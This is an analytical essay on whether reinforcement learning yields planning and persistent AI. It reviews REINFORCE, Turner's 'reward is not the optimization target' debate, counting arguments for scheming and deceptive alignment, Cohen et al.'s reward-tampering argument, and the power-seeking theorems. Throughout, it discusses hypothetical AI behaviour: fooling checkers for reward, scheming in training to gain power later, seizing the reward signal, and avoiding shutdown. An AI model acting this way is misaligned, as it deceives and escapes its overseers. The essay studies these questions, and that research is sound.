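# Idealized-optimizer assumptions in arguments about what reinforcement learning produces

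## What reinforcement learning does and what selection arguments assume

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have used it for board games, robots and, in recent years, the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Writers on AI safety have also drawn predictions from it. Many of them reason that training favours success, that a system which plans ahead and avoids shutdown succeeds more often, and that training will therefore produce such systems. This reasoning usually relies on an idealization, which is that the system training produces will have the traits of the system that would earn the most reward. How much of the prediction holds without that idealization depends on how training works, and a very small example can show the main points.

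### An agent in three rooms

In a simple example, an agent (the program that acts) starts in the first of three rooms in a row. In each room it can stop or continue. Stopping gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Continuing gives no reward and leads to the next room, except in the third room, where it gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The rooms are the states, the situations in which the agent has to act. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here three numbers fully specify the policy, the probabilities of continuing in rooms one, two and three. Modern systems have far too many states to list, and a neural network computes the probabilities.

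The return of an episode is its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for every step of delay. An agent that always continues therefore has a return of 5γ², while one that stops at once has a return of 1. Continuing is better when γ is above about 0.45, and stopping is better below that. For example, continuing has a return of 4.05 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.8 at γ = 0.4.

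An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy continues in all three rooms, and anyone can find it by working backwards from the last room, since the rules are known and short. Nobody can do this for most tasks of practical interest. Backgammon has some 10²⁰ positions, and a program that plays it at expert level may still choose badly in positions that expert games never reach, so its score does not show that it would choose optimally in every position, as an optimal policy does.

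### The policy-gradient update

Training has to start from some existing policy and move it towards higher return. Policy-gradient methods do this by raising the probability of sampled actions in proportion to how well they turned out. The classic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

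Here θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action aₜ that the agent took in state sₜ. Gₜ is the return from that step to the end of the episode. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that raises the action's probability fastest, and α is a small step size. The algorithm runs an episode with the current policy, then, for each action the agent took, shifts the weights slightly to make that action more probable in that state, with a larger shift the higher the return that followed. (For a discounted return, the exact version also multiplies each update by γᵗ, which shrinks the updates for late steps.) Most versions also subtract a baseline from Gₜ, such as the average return, so that a worse-than-average outcome makes the action less probable. The baseline reduces noise without changing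 the average direction of the update.

The formula includes only actions that the agent took. An action that never occurs has no return, so reward cannot directly change its probability. That probability can still change as a side effect of training on something else, because the probabilities in a state must add up to 1 and the network uses the same weights in many states. Each update is small and starts from the current weights. On average, it points in the direction in which expected return rises fastest from there, assuming the agent behaves at every other step as it does now.

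That supposition matters, as the agent in the three rooms shows. If it begins with a 10% chance of continuing in each room, it will collect the reward of 5 in one episode out of a thousand. With γ = 0.9, continuing in room one earns 0.92 on average if the agent keeps its 10% chance of continuing in the later rooms, because it mostly stops in room two and receives a discounted reward. Stopping at once earns 1. The average update in room one therefore makes continuing rarer and moves the agent away from the optimal policy. If the same agent starts with a 50% chance of continuing in each room, continuing in room one earns 1.67 on average, and the average update makes it more frequent. The two cases have the same reward, learning rule and optimal policy, and differ only in the agent's starting probabilities.

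The agent that starts at 10% may still recover. In the few episodes that get further, the updates in rooms two and three favour continuing, and enough of these updates can raise the value of continuing in room one above 1. Convergence theorems give conditions under which this recovery is certain, though not necessarily quick.

### The selection argument

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the general idea in terms of cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside a network that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind rewarded behaviour, so one should expect trained systems to have patterns whose behaviour gets those same patterns strengthened. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue along similar lines for planning and for persistence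 in particular. Written out as premises, the argument for planning runs:

1. Training changes a policy in the direction of higher return.
2. On tasks whose reward depends on long chains of consequences, the policy with the highest return plans, that is, it chooses actions by internally evaluating what they will lead to.
3. The trained policy shares the traits of the policy with the highest return.
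4. Therefore the trained policy plans.

The argument for persistence has the same form:

1. Training changes a policy in the direction of higher return.
2. An agent that someone switches off before the task is done collects no further reward, so the policy with the highest return prevents interruption where it can.
3. The trained policy shares the traits of the policy with the highest return.
4. Therefore the trained policy prevents interruption where it can.

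Premise 3 is the optimality step, the inference from "the best policy does X" to "the trained policy does X". Authors seldom state it explicitly, and few would defend it in this form. Ngo and colleagues offer a weaker version as a heuristic: other things equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. They also describe their analysis as pre-formal. This weaker version supports only a weaker conclusion, and evidence is needed to determine how much weaker.

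The premises about the best policy also have problems. Return depends only on behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the three-room example, a policy made of three fixed probabilities, each equal to 1, earns the full return of 4.05 without evaluating any consequences, so the argument that policies will plan needs another reason. Ngo and colleagues argue that planning is often an efficient way to use limited data, and that it matters most when dependencies stretch over long periods. They therefore expect that developers will build networks that can plan and that optimization "will push policies to develop internally-represented goals". Their reason depends on data being scarce, because an agent with unlimited experience of every state could do without planning.

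*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly includes "optimal kludges" among the candidates that would earn maximum reward. These are bundles of narrow drives and rote habits that together cover every training situation. The post argues against expecting them on the grounds that a bundle does badly whenever training introduces an environment for which it has no habit, and the updates then strengthen whatever more general motivation did well there. It grants that a narrow enough range of training incentives would remove this pressure toward general motivations. Whether a general motivation would be to seek reward itself is a separate dispute.

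Arguments about persistence usually start from Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which claims that some subgoals help with almost any final goal, and Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Ngo and colleagues point out that survival then matters only until the coffee arrives, so the worrying case requires long-term goals. They also describe a second route, in which a policy that already has such a goal behaves well in training in order to keep the goal and be deployed, and the resulting reward strengthens the goal. This route doesn't require an optimal policy, but the policy must already have the goal and know enough about the training process.

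### Four departures from the ideal

Real training differs from a search for the best policy in four respects, and each could break the optimality step.

- Training is finite, so it can end while the policy still lacks traits that pay off only close to the optimum.
- Training takes local steps, so it can head for a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would earn more.
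- Training uses on-policy data, meaning episodes that the current policy itself produced, so a behaviour that the policy never tries gets no reinforcement however well it would pay.
- Training has a start that is not neutral, so the habits in the network at the outset influence what it tries and, through that, which policy it ends up with.

Exploration failures are easy to produce even without a neural network. One classic test used 2,000 random problems, each with ten actions of unknown average reward, and gave simple learners 1,000 tries per problem. A learner that always took the action with the best average so far found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards, and it never went back to that action. A learner that picked at random one time in ten usually found the best action but kept making random choices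 afterward.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from an idealized policy-gradient setup. It suggests that many language models finish training without certain kinds of reward hacking (collecting reward through flaws in the scoring) because they never tried them, even though those hacks would have earned them more reward. It also describes a path-dependent case in which a few early penalties for a crude hack stop the model from exploring a subtler version that would have earned more. These conjectures are plausible, but the post reports no experiment on them. It recommends treating reward as evidence that updates a prior and predicting from the result, which means the trait with the largest update may not be the one that prevails.

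Departures from the idealized optimizer can also favour planning and persistence. *Physics of RL*, a post on toy scaling laws, discusses the "learnability" of a motivation, meaning that training may favour one motivation over another because its reward improves faster, whatever its final level. Explicit reasoning about reward might help a model find effective strategies early, or narrower drives might do that better. Finite training could therefore affect the result in either direction, as could a starting point that already contains planning or talk of self-preservation.

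### Reinforcement learning on language models today

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a network that has already had a very large amount of training. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the process for six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. In pretraining, which accounts for most of the computation, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 15.1 trillion tokens of text and code. A second phase continues the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data, which already include records of agents at work. Reinforcement learning then begins on five separate copies of the model, each for a different domain, such as search or tool use. Each copy works on tasks in a setting suited to its domain, which may be an isolated computer, a search tool or a program that plays the part of a user. A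 checking procedure called a verifier grades the result, and the update makes the behaviour that led to good grades more likely.

The team then merges the five copies into one by combining their weights and trains the result on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 of the 13.3 days of post-training, and imitation took the rest. The finished model therefore differs from what a reward-driven search alone would produce, and its traits may come from any of these stages.

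Results for the smaller models in *K2-Horizon* show how much the starting point for reinforcement learning can matter. For two of them, reinforcement learning on coding worked better when it started from a copy already trained on mathematics than from the base model. For the smallest, the mathematics recipe caused entropy collapse, a loss of variety in the model's outputs that leaves a policy-gradient method few different outputs to select from. The team avoided this by alternating mathematics and coding.

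The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a four-week reinforcement learning run on about 10,500 processors, with more than 100 million rollouts, or sampled episodes. Capabilities were still improving as computation grew, and the team saw no sign of a plateau. Test scores measure return only indirectly, but a policy that is still improving is not yet optimal.

The update rules in use descend from REINFORCE, and some of their departures from an idealized optimizer are part of their design. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at each task from the most recent frozen copy of the policy and scores each attempt relative to the others. If every attempt fails equally, the relative scores are all zero and the reward gives no learning signal for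 that task. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability much in a single round. A KL penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. Because of this penalty, even a perfect optimizer would produce a compromise between return and closeness to the reference, rather than the policy with the highest return.

### Kinds of evidence

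The following sections review the evidence on the optimality step, starting with conceptual arguments about what an update does to a network. They then cover theorems about optimal policies, theorems with weaker premises, the theory of policy-gradient training, experiments on small agents, and experiments on and observations of language models.

Theorems, experiments on small agents, and studies of language models can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they concern different things. A theorem about optimal policies holds for every system that meets its premises, but a trained network may meet none of them. Researchers can train a small agent from random weights hundreds of times and vary one factor, but the agent has no pretrained habits and its tasks are simple. Language models are the systems people worry about, but a single behaviour in a language model has several possible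 sources. If a model works around a shutdown command, the cause could be reward for finishing tasks, text about machines that avoid shutdown, or the wording of the instructions. Separating these causes requires comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and developers do not often publish both.

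## Arguments from how reward updates a network

The best-known objection to the optimality step starts from the update rule. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. He had believed the opposite even after a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, and he thought many textbook authors still did.

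His claim is narrower than the title suggests. He uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward, such as a cleaning robot that would rather press its own reward button than clean. He later limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without building an explicit model of the environment. The claim is not directly about planning, since a robot could plan elaborate ways of tidying a house and care nothing for reward. But it is relevant to arguments that training produces planning and persistence, because those arguments also infer what training produces from what earns reward.

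### Reward as an update signal

In the REINFORCE formula, the return only multiplies a weight change, and the network need not receive it as an input. Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The computations active at that moment concern trash, the arm and the can, so the updates strengthen habits such as grabbing trash that appears in the middle of the camera's view. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button if it later learned that the button triggers the updates, given that no past update has strengthened a tendency to act for the button's sake.

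He allows that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be has that thought reinforced too, and may come to care about reward for itself. He thinks this mostly happens to agents that already make some decisions for the sake of reward.

Late in 2022 Turner corrected the essay's claim that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, which is not true in general. The update makes certain actions more probable in certain situations, and many different internal changes could do that. To conclude that thoughts about trash become stronger, he has to assume that networks change most easily in ways that follow the concepts they already have. That is plausible, but the update formula does not imply it, and Turner is unsure how well English descriptions of thoughts fit gradient updates.

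### Why convergence theorems do not settle it

Convergence theorems seem to support the optimality step, since they give conditions under which a learning algorithm must reach an optimal policy. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a distant state carries a huge reward, its value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the best policy heads towards it. If drugs on the far side of the world were rewarding enough, such a learner would inevitably travel there. People avoid this because they do not try everything. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

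The strength of this objection depends on the behaviour in question. Trying everything would be fatal in the physical world, but an agent can safely try far more in an isolated computer that resets after each attempt. If a policy has a one-in-ten-million chance of showing some behaviour per attempt, a run of 100 million attempts, roughly the scale the Reflection Team reported for its Beam model, would contain that behaviour about ten times on average. At one in a trillion, the chance of seeing it even once is about one in 10,000. This calculation simplifies a good deal, because the attempts cover many different tasks and one lucky sample moves the weights only slightly. Still, limited exploration is a good reason to doubt predictions of long, elaborate schemes but not of short tricks that fool a checking program.

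### What goes along with reward

Turner also answers the selection argument. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Selection therefore cannot favour an agent that aims at reward over one that aims at the task.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this holds only while the things that accompany reward are perfectly correlated with it. He argued that a system that understands the world well will score better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the first approach. Suppose two agents can each solve 60% of a set of coding tasks, and the checker can be fooled on 5% of all tasks. An agent that writes honest code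 passes 60%. An agent that aims at passing also fools the checker on 5% of the 40% it cannot solve, and so passes 62%. The two agents behave alike on the other 98% of tasks, so the updates there favour neither. All the pressure towards aiming at reward comes from the remaining 2%, and only if the policy tries to fool the checker there.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied that timing matters. Reward and task completion may coincide in the first examples an agent meets, and it may come to want to complete the task, get the reward or both. If it settles on the task and then becomes able to understand its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change its aims. Richard Ngo, lead author of the paper that made the selection argument for planning, agreed that agents can learn other goals before training converges. Lukas Finnveden thought Byrnes's account plausible where reward departs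 from the task only in extreme cases, such as an AI seizing control of the reward signal. He found it less plausible where small departures are always present, as when human raters nearly always slightly prefer an answer written to please them. The disagreement is therefore about how often a particular reward function is wrong in ways the policy can find.

### The evolution analogy

Turner also answers the selection argument with the example of evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes), but it did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such. This counterexample shows that selecting for X does not always produce something that optimizes X, which is all Turner needed to show. It doesn't show how often the inference fails.

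The example of evolution also suggests a different conclusion about planning, that a blind, local process can produce planners whose goals differ from the quantity it selected for. Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, points out that evolution has no model of anything, yet it produced humans, who build detailed models of the world and plan with them, for instance to win a game of Go.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more alarming argument from evolution, that AIs built with methods like today's would have preferences very different from human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their case, objects that an extended metaphor is not a theory that data could refute. Using the analogy in either direction also calls for caution because evolution changes genes, which then shape a brain that goes on learning, whereas reinforcement learning changes the weights that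 produce the behaviour. Christiano also doubted what Turner infers from human learning, because human brains do much besides searching for high reward.

### Pretraining and the note of 2025

In discussing his view in 2022, Turner considered whether an agent early in training might think "putting trash away will lead to reward", act on the thought and have it reinforced. He replied by asking why, if the trash happens to be in a blue room, we shouldn't expect the agent to think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue" and have that reinforced instead. The two thoughts look equally arbitrary for a network that starts from random weights.

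Turner has since withdrawn the answer for language models, which do not start from random weights. In a note dated 2025, he writes that he had not understood that pretraining would allow thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human ratings "may well reinforce such thoughts". He adds that the question is still empirical. He had noted in the original essay that he had not yet analysed pretraining.

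The note does not change his account of the update, but it removes one reason to expect that reward-focused thoughts will be missing when reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining text contains a great deal about tests, graders, scores and people who game them, and very little about agents that tidy up to make walls blue. A model that has read about machines resisting shutdown can likewise produce reasoning about persistence before it has received any reward. Reinforcement learning may then strengthen that reasoning, weaken it or leave it alone, depending on what happened in the attempts where it appeared.

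### Whether a simple method can train a planner

Gwern's main reply to Turner is that the training method and the trained network are separate algorithms. A model-free method can train a network that itself plans or learns from reward. His example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns from REINFORCE to pull the left lever. If the levers swap, it keeps pulling left until many more updates reverse this. The result is different for a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, if it receives the history of its rewards and the levers swap during training. With its weights frozen, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times after a swap and then switches.

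It is right to switch levers after a few failures. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time, the bad one 20%, and the network has learned that there is about a 1% chance that the levers have just swapped. The bad lever fails four times as often as the good one, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds rise from about 0.01 to 0.04, 0.16, 0.65 and 2.6, so switching becomes the better bet after the fourth failure in a row. A network that does this behaves as though it held and updated beliefs about the levers, although REINFORCE contains no such beliefs.

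The example refutes any claim that model-free training cannot produce a system that responds intelligently to reward, but it shows less about Turner's own claim. With the levers, getting the reward and doing the task are the same thing, so the example cannot distinguish an agent that wants reward from one that wants to find the rewarding lever, which was Turner's test. The network also needed a record of its rewards and a training environment in which the levers swapped. Gwern notes that a one-line rule, which switches levers when recent rewards are low, could replace the network and use far less computation. The behaviour is therefore weak evidence of planning, since a simple habit can produce the same behaviour.

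*General agents need world models* (2025) cites several other studies suggesting that model-free agents learn implicit models of their environment and perhaps planning procedures.

Gwern and Turner also disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which combines a network that estimates who is winning with a search through possible moves. Turner argued that reward is not its optimization target, because most of its strength comes from the learned estimates and not from searching on the reward. Gwern replied that the search, given enough time, converges on the true value of every position and corrects the network's errors, so the system as a whole optimizes the reward. This reply relies on the idealization that Turner objects to, because no real search of Go gets that far. Gwern also made an observation that does not rely on it. Go programs of this type are known for giving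 up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, which fits a system that optimizes for winning, the thing the reward measured, better than one that optimizes for territory.

### Selection by researchers

Gradient descent selects for reward, and so do researchers when they compare algorithms, settings and finished models by score and keep the best. They may therefore use a policy that a single run would never reach. Turner thinks selection by researchers is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

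A rough measure supports his view that selection among runs is weaker than the updates within a run. Picking the best of 100 runs supplies at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection, while a single run applies a long series of updates to every weight. But researchers' choices can make up for poor exploration. If one run in fifty finds a trick that raises the score, and the developers look only at scores, they will keep that run and the trick will reach users. Developers who read the transcripts may discard the run. The outcome depends on each team's habits, not on the update rule.

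### An idealized agent that doubts what reward means

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, idealize much more than Turner or his critics. They study a formal agent that receives observations about its goal, such as rewards, and plans in an environment that it does not fully know. Two explanations fit everything it has seen. Reward may indicate something about the world, such as a clean room, or the arrival of the reward signal may itself be the goal. A cleaning robot could test this by making the signal read "clean" while the room is still dirty. If the reward arrives, the clean-room explanation is false, and no observation can refute the other one. Such an agent has reason to take control of its reward and then to stop people from taking that control back, so this is also an argument for persistence.

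The argument rests on six assumptions, here in paraphrase:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no large bias against the hypothesis that the reward signal itself is the goal.
4. Testing that hypothesis costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
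6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

None of these assumptions involves gradients, sampled data or a starting point for training. Those about hypotheses, rational learning and bias describe the agent that training is supposed to produce, and only the one about bias concerns a property of learning. The remaining assumptions concern the agent's circumstances and power. Training therefore enters the argument almost entirely as a process that has already succeeded. The agent also reasons about reward as evidence, while a policy trained with REINFORCE may never observe its reward.

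Michael Cohen has defended the step from training to such an agent. He considers an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each new game and then pursue that. He concludes that an agent that collects reward extremely well in general must be trying to collect reward, and he expects it to do the same in other settings. The point about the games is sound and close to Gwern's levers, since an environment that requires learning from reward on the spot will favour agents that do it. The rest of the argument repeats the optimality step, because it assumes an agent that already does extremely well everywhere.

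Cohen grants several exceptions. An agent that has only seen chess boards would probably be strongly biased towards thinking that winning at chess is the goal. An agent that cares only about the near future may decide the test isn't worth running, and one that has stopped learning cannot run it. He also allows that tying an agent closely to a policy that imitates humans could break the assumption about rational learning, though he expects this approach to become much less useful once reinforcement learning outperforms people. The KL penalty in current training is a loose version of this, tying the agent to a pretrained model instead of a human imitator.

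### Counting arguments

Another group of arguments depends on which kind of policy is more numerous among the many that would do well in training, rather than on which policy earns the most reward. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys.

The best-known use of this form of argument is in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long study of whether AIs will perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. His basic concern is that performing well in training may be a good strategy for gaining power in general. If so, a very wide range of goals would lead an AI to perform well, while the goals of a non-schemer that performs well are much more specific. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human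 model that developers pretrain and then train on human feedback over diverse, long tasks. The estimate also assumes that the model is coherently goal-directed and understands its situation, which amounts to assuming something close to planning.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the inference, mainly because the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary machine learning. If a network has learned to sort pictures into two classes, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways it could label ten new ones, and only one is entirely correct. If training picked at random from the networks that fit the training pictures, with every labelling of the new ones equally likely, it would produce a network that got all ten right about once in a thousand tries. Trained networks do far better than that, so training does not pick networks this way.

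The mistake is easy to state in symbols. Let *w(g)* be the probability that training arrives at goal *g*. Among the goals that perform well, the probability of a schemer is

$$P(\text{schemer}) = \frac{\sum_{g \in \text{schemer goals}} w(g)}{\sum_{g \in \text{all goals that perform well}} w(g)}$$

A pure count sets every *w(g)* equal. With 1,000 schemer goals and 10 others, the probability of a schemer is then about 99%. If training is 1,000 times as likely to reach each of the 10 others, the probability falls to about 9%. The result depends on the weights as well as the count, and the argument gives no information about the weights. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such reasoning to that of creationists who count the possible proteins, note how few of them work and conclude that nature could not have found the working ones by chance.

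Defenders reply to the parallel with overfitting that networks generalize well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that make them do so, and that someone reasoning before those methods existed would have been right to expect trouble. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't give a probability, because the weights for schemers are unknown with or without those methods. Carlsmith himself warns that comparing numbers of goals can mislead by "neglecting the full power of the selection pressure" that training applies. For example, schemers must do extra reasoning about their long-term plans, which may reduce their reward.

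### Path dependence

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger distinguishes two ways training could move through the space of possible networks. With high path dependence, runs of the same setup can produce very different models, so predicting the result requires knowing the steps along the way, how long the path is and how much each step improves performance. With low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. He treats these as the ends of a continuum and leans slightly towards low path dependence.

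He cites evidence for both. Copies of the language model BERT trained further on the same data sometimes did equally well on related tasks and sometimes differed completely, and reinforcement learning runs with identical setups may succeed or learn almost nothing. In the other direction, networks learning arithmetic can perform poorly for a long time and then learn the exact algorithm. Other work found that gradient descent reaches a given solution with about the same probability as drawing random networks and keeping those that perform well.

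That last result suggests a more defensible way to count. If training resembles a random draw of networks, one should count networks rather than goals, and a goal that many random networks implement would get a high weight. Nobody has such a count for scheming or for planning.

The evidence for low path dependence comes from networks trained on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data, so an early difference changes what the network learns from next, as with the three-room agents that started at 10% and 50%. Hubinger's own example of reinforcement learning is one of high path dependence. For that kind of training, predictions that leave out the starting point deserve less trust than his overall lean toward low path dependence suggests.

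Hubinger concludes that deceptive alignment, his term for roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming, is the default outcome. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* summarizes his reasons: the route to a deceptive model is shorter and improves performance quickly along the way, and the deceptive model is simpler, though slower. However, he assumes that training is thorough enough for every candidate model to perform perfectly, even after developers have searched for its failures. So he still assumes that training finds an optimal policy, though he doesn't idealize which one it finds.

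### What argument can settle without measurement

Argument can show that an inference is invalid or that something is possible, and it can often give the direction of a pressure. It can rarely give the size, and when two pressures oppose each other, the outcome depends on their relative sizes. Carlsmith, for example, compares the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning with the advantage that schemers may have simpler goals. He guesses that the disadvantage is substantially larger, but allows that it might be too small to stand out from the noise of training. A better estimate would require measuring how often a policy tries a behaviour before any reward has strengthened it, how much extra reward the behaviour brings, and how much the results vary between runs.

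The two sides agree more about persistence than their conclusions suggest. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped to produce the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want control of its reward button, if only to keep its values from changing in ways it would not endorse. Cohen and colleagues expect it to want the same control to secure the reward. Both predictions assume an agent that already has goals, understands its training and plans ahead. We can't tell from the form of the update rule whether training will produce such an agent.

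## Theorems about optimal policies

Before Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target, he led the best-known attempt to prove that optimal agents seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses a dispute between researchers who expect intelligent agents to gather resources and resist deactivation whatever their goals, and researchers who think this projects human instincts onto machines. Its theorems do not depend on psychology. For a given environment, they compare how many possible reward functions make it optimal to keep options open with how many do not. Where the theorems apply, a proof can replace the informal premise that the best policy avoids interruption.

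The environment is a finite Markov decision process, a standard model with finitely many states and actions and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure how much of it a state offers, they draw reward functions at random from some distribution 𝒟, work out what the optimal policy for each one would earn from that state, and take the average:

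$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal return from state s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the rest into a weighted average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

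Their main example has eight states. The agent starts at a junction, from which it can go to a shutdown state that it can never leave, or into one of two rooms. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two inner states. In the right room the agent can stay in either inner state for as long as it likes. In the left room it can stay in only one, because the other is an alcove that it must leave on the next step. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the POWER of the three places is:

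| Where the agent is | POWER | At γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown state | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left room, in the state where it can stay | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.61 |
| Right room, in either inner state | 2/3 | 0.67 |

After shutdown the agent collects the same reward forever, and a single random draw averages 1/2. In the right room the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. In the left room, let x be the reward of the state where the agent can stay and y the reward of the alcove. Staying earns x per step. Alternating, starting with a move to the alcove, earns (y + γx)/(1 + γ). The better of these two options earns (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ), and averaging this over the draws gives the formula in the table.

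The POWER of shutdown is 1/2 rather than zero because, in the model, shutdown is a state with its own reward. If the reward function rewards only shutdown, the agent's optimal action is to shut down.

### Counting reward functions

POWER therefore depends on the distribution of rewards, and a suitable distribution can make any state look powerful. To define what holds for "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take one reward function and reassign its values to the states in every possible way. They call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit and count how many functions in it favour each action.

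A reward function that gives 1 in a single state and 0 in the other seven has eight members in its orbit. Going left is best for the three members that reward a state in the left room, going right is best for the three that reward a state in the right room, and shutting down is best for the one that rewards the shutdown state. For the remaining member, which rewards the junction, all choices are equally good because the agent never returns there. The right room's advantage over the left appears with other reward functions, such as one that gives 1 in both an inner state of the right room and the alcove on the left. The agent can then collect that reward at every step on the right but only at every second step on the left.

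The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of an environment. The larger part contains a copy of the smaller one if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern of visits available in the smaller part into one available in the larger part. In that case, for any reward function and any discount factor, at least as many members of the function's orbit (the reward functions obtained by permuting its rewards among states) favour the larger part as favour the smaller one. If a member makes the smaller part strictly better, swapping the rewards of corresponding states gives a member that makes the larger part strictly better. Each member that favours the smaller part has its own partner, so these members cannot outnumber those that favour the larger part.

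Few environments contain exact copies. Turner and colleagues need a weaker condition for agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case of γ = 1. They prove that if such an agent can reach several states that it could occupy forever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent that enters it can't reach the others. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single game-over state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states reachable. Most reward functions on those states therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's score.

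Seeking POWER is not the same as acting optimally. In one counterexample, going north has a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east has 2/3, but with random rewards north-east is optimal two times out of three. North leads to three possible end states, but north-east is the shorter way to two of them. An agent whose favourite is one of those two has no reason to go north.

### What the agent has not discovered

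An appendix to the same paper gives an example about exploration. An agent has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left it can easily reach two end states. On the right there are three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the other actions lead to the third. With uniformly random rewards and no discounting, a fully informed agent has more POWER on the right, by 0.75 to 0.67. An agent that learns by trying actions will practically never find the two rare end states, so the right effectively has one end state for it, and the left is better, by 0.67 to 0.5. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for such limited agents, but they prove no theorem about what limited agents tend to do.

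The theorems concern persistence only, since an optimal policy need not plan, as in the three-room example.

Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, but they expect the main conclusions to generalize. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the theorems in support of worries about power-seeking but describes them as "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent". Turner himself now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment work.

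### Krakovna and Kramár's extension to trained agents

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind try to extend the result to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They drop the assumption that the agent optimizes the reward it was trained on, and suppose instead that it learns some goal, represented as a reward function, that fits its behaviour in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action was the best one in each state it visited. In CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, the set includes both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end.

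The agent now reaches a state it has never seen, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. Suppose its goal assigns a reward of 10 to the shutdown state and 1 to another state that it could keep returning to, and that these returns count as five visits after discounting. Shutdown is worth 10 and returning is worth 5, so the agent accepts shutdown. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and returning is worth 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swapped goal fits the training record just as well, because the agent saw neither state in training.

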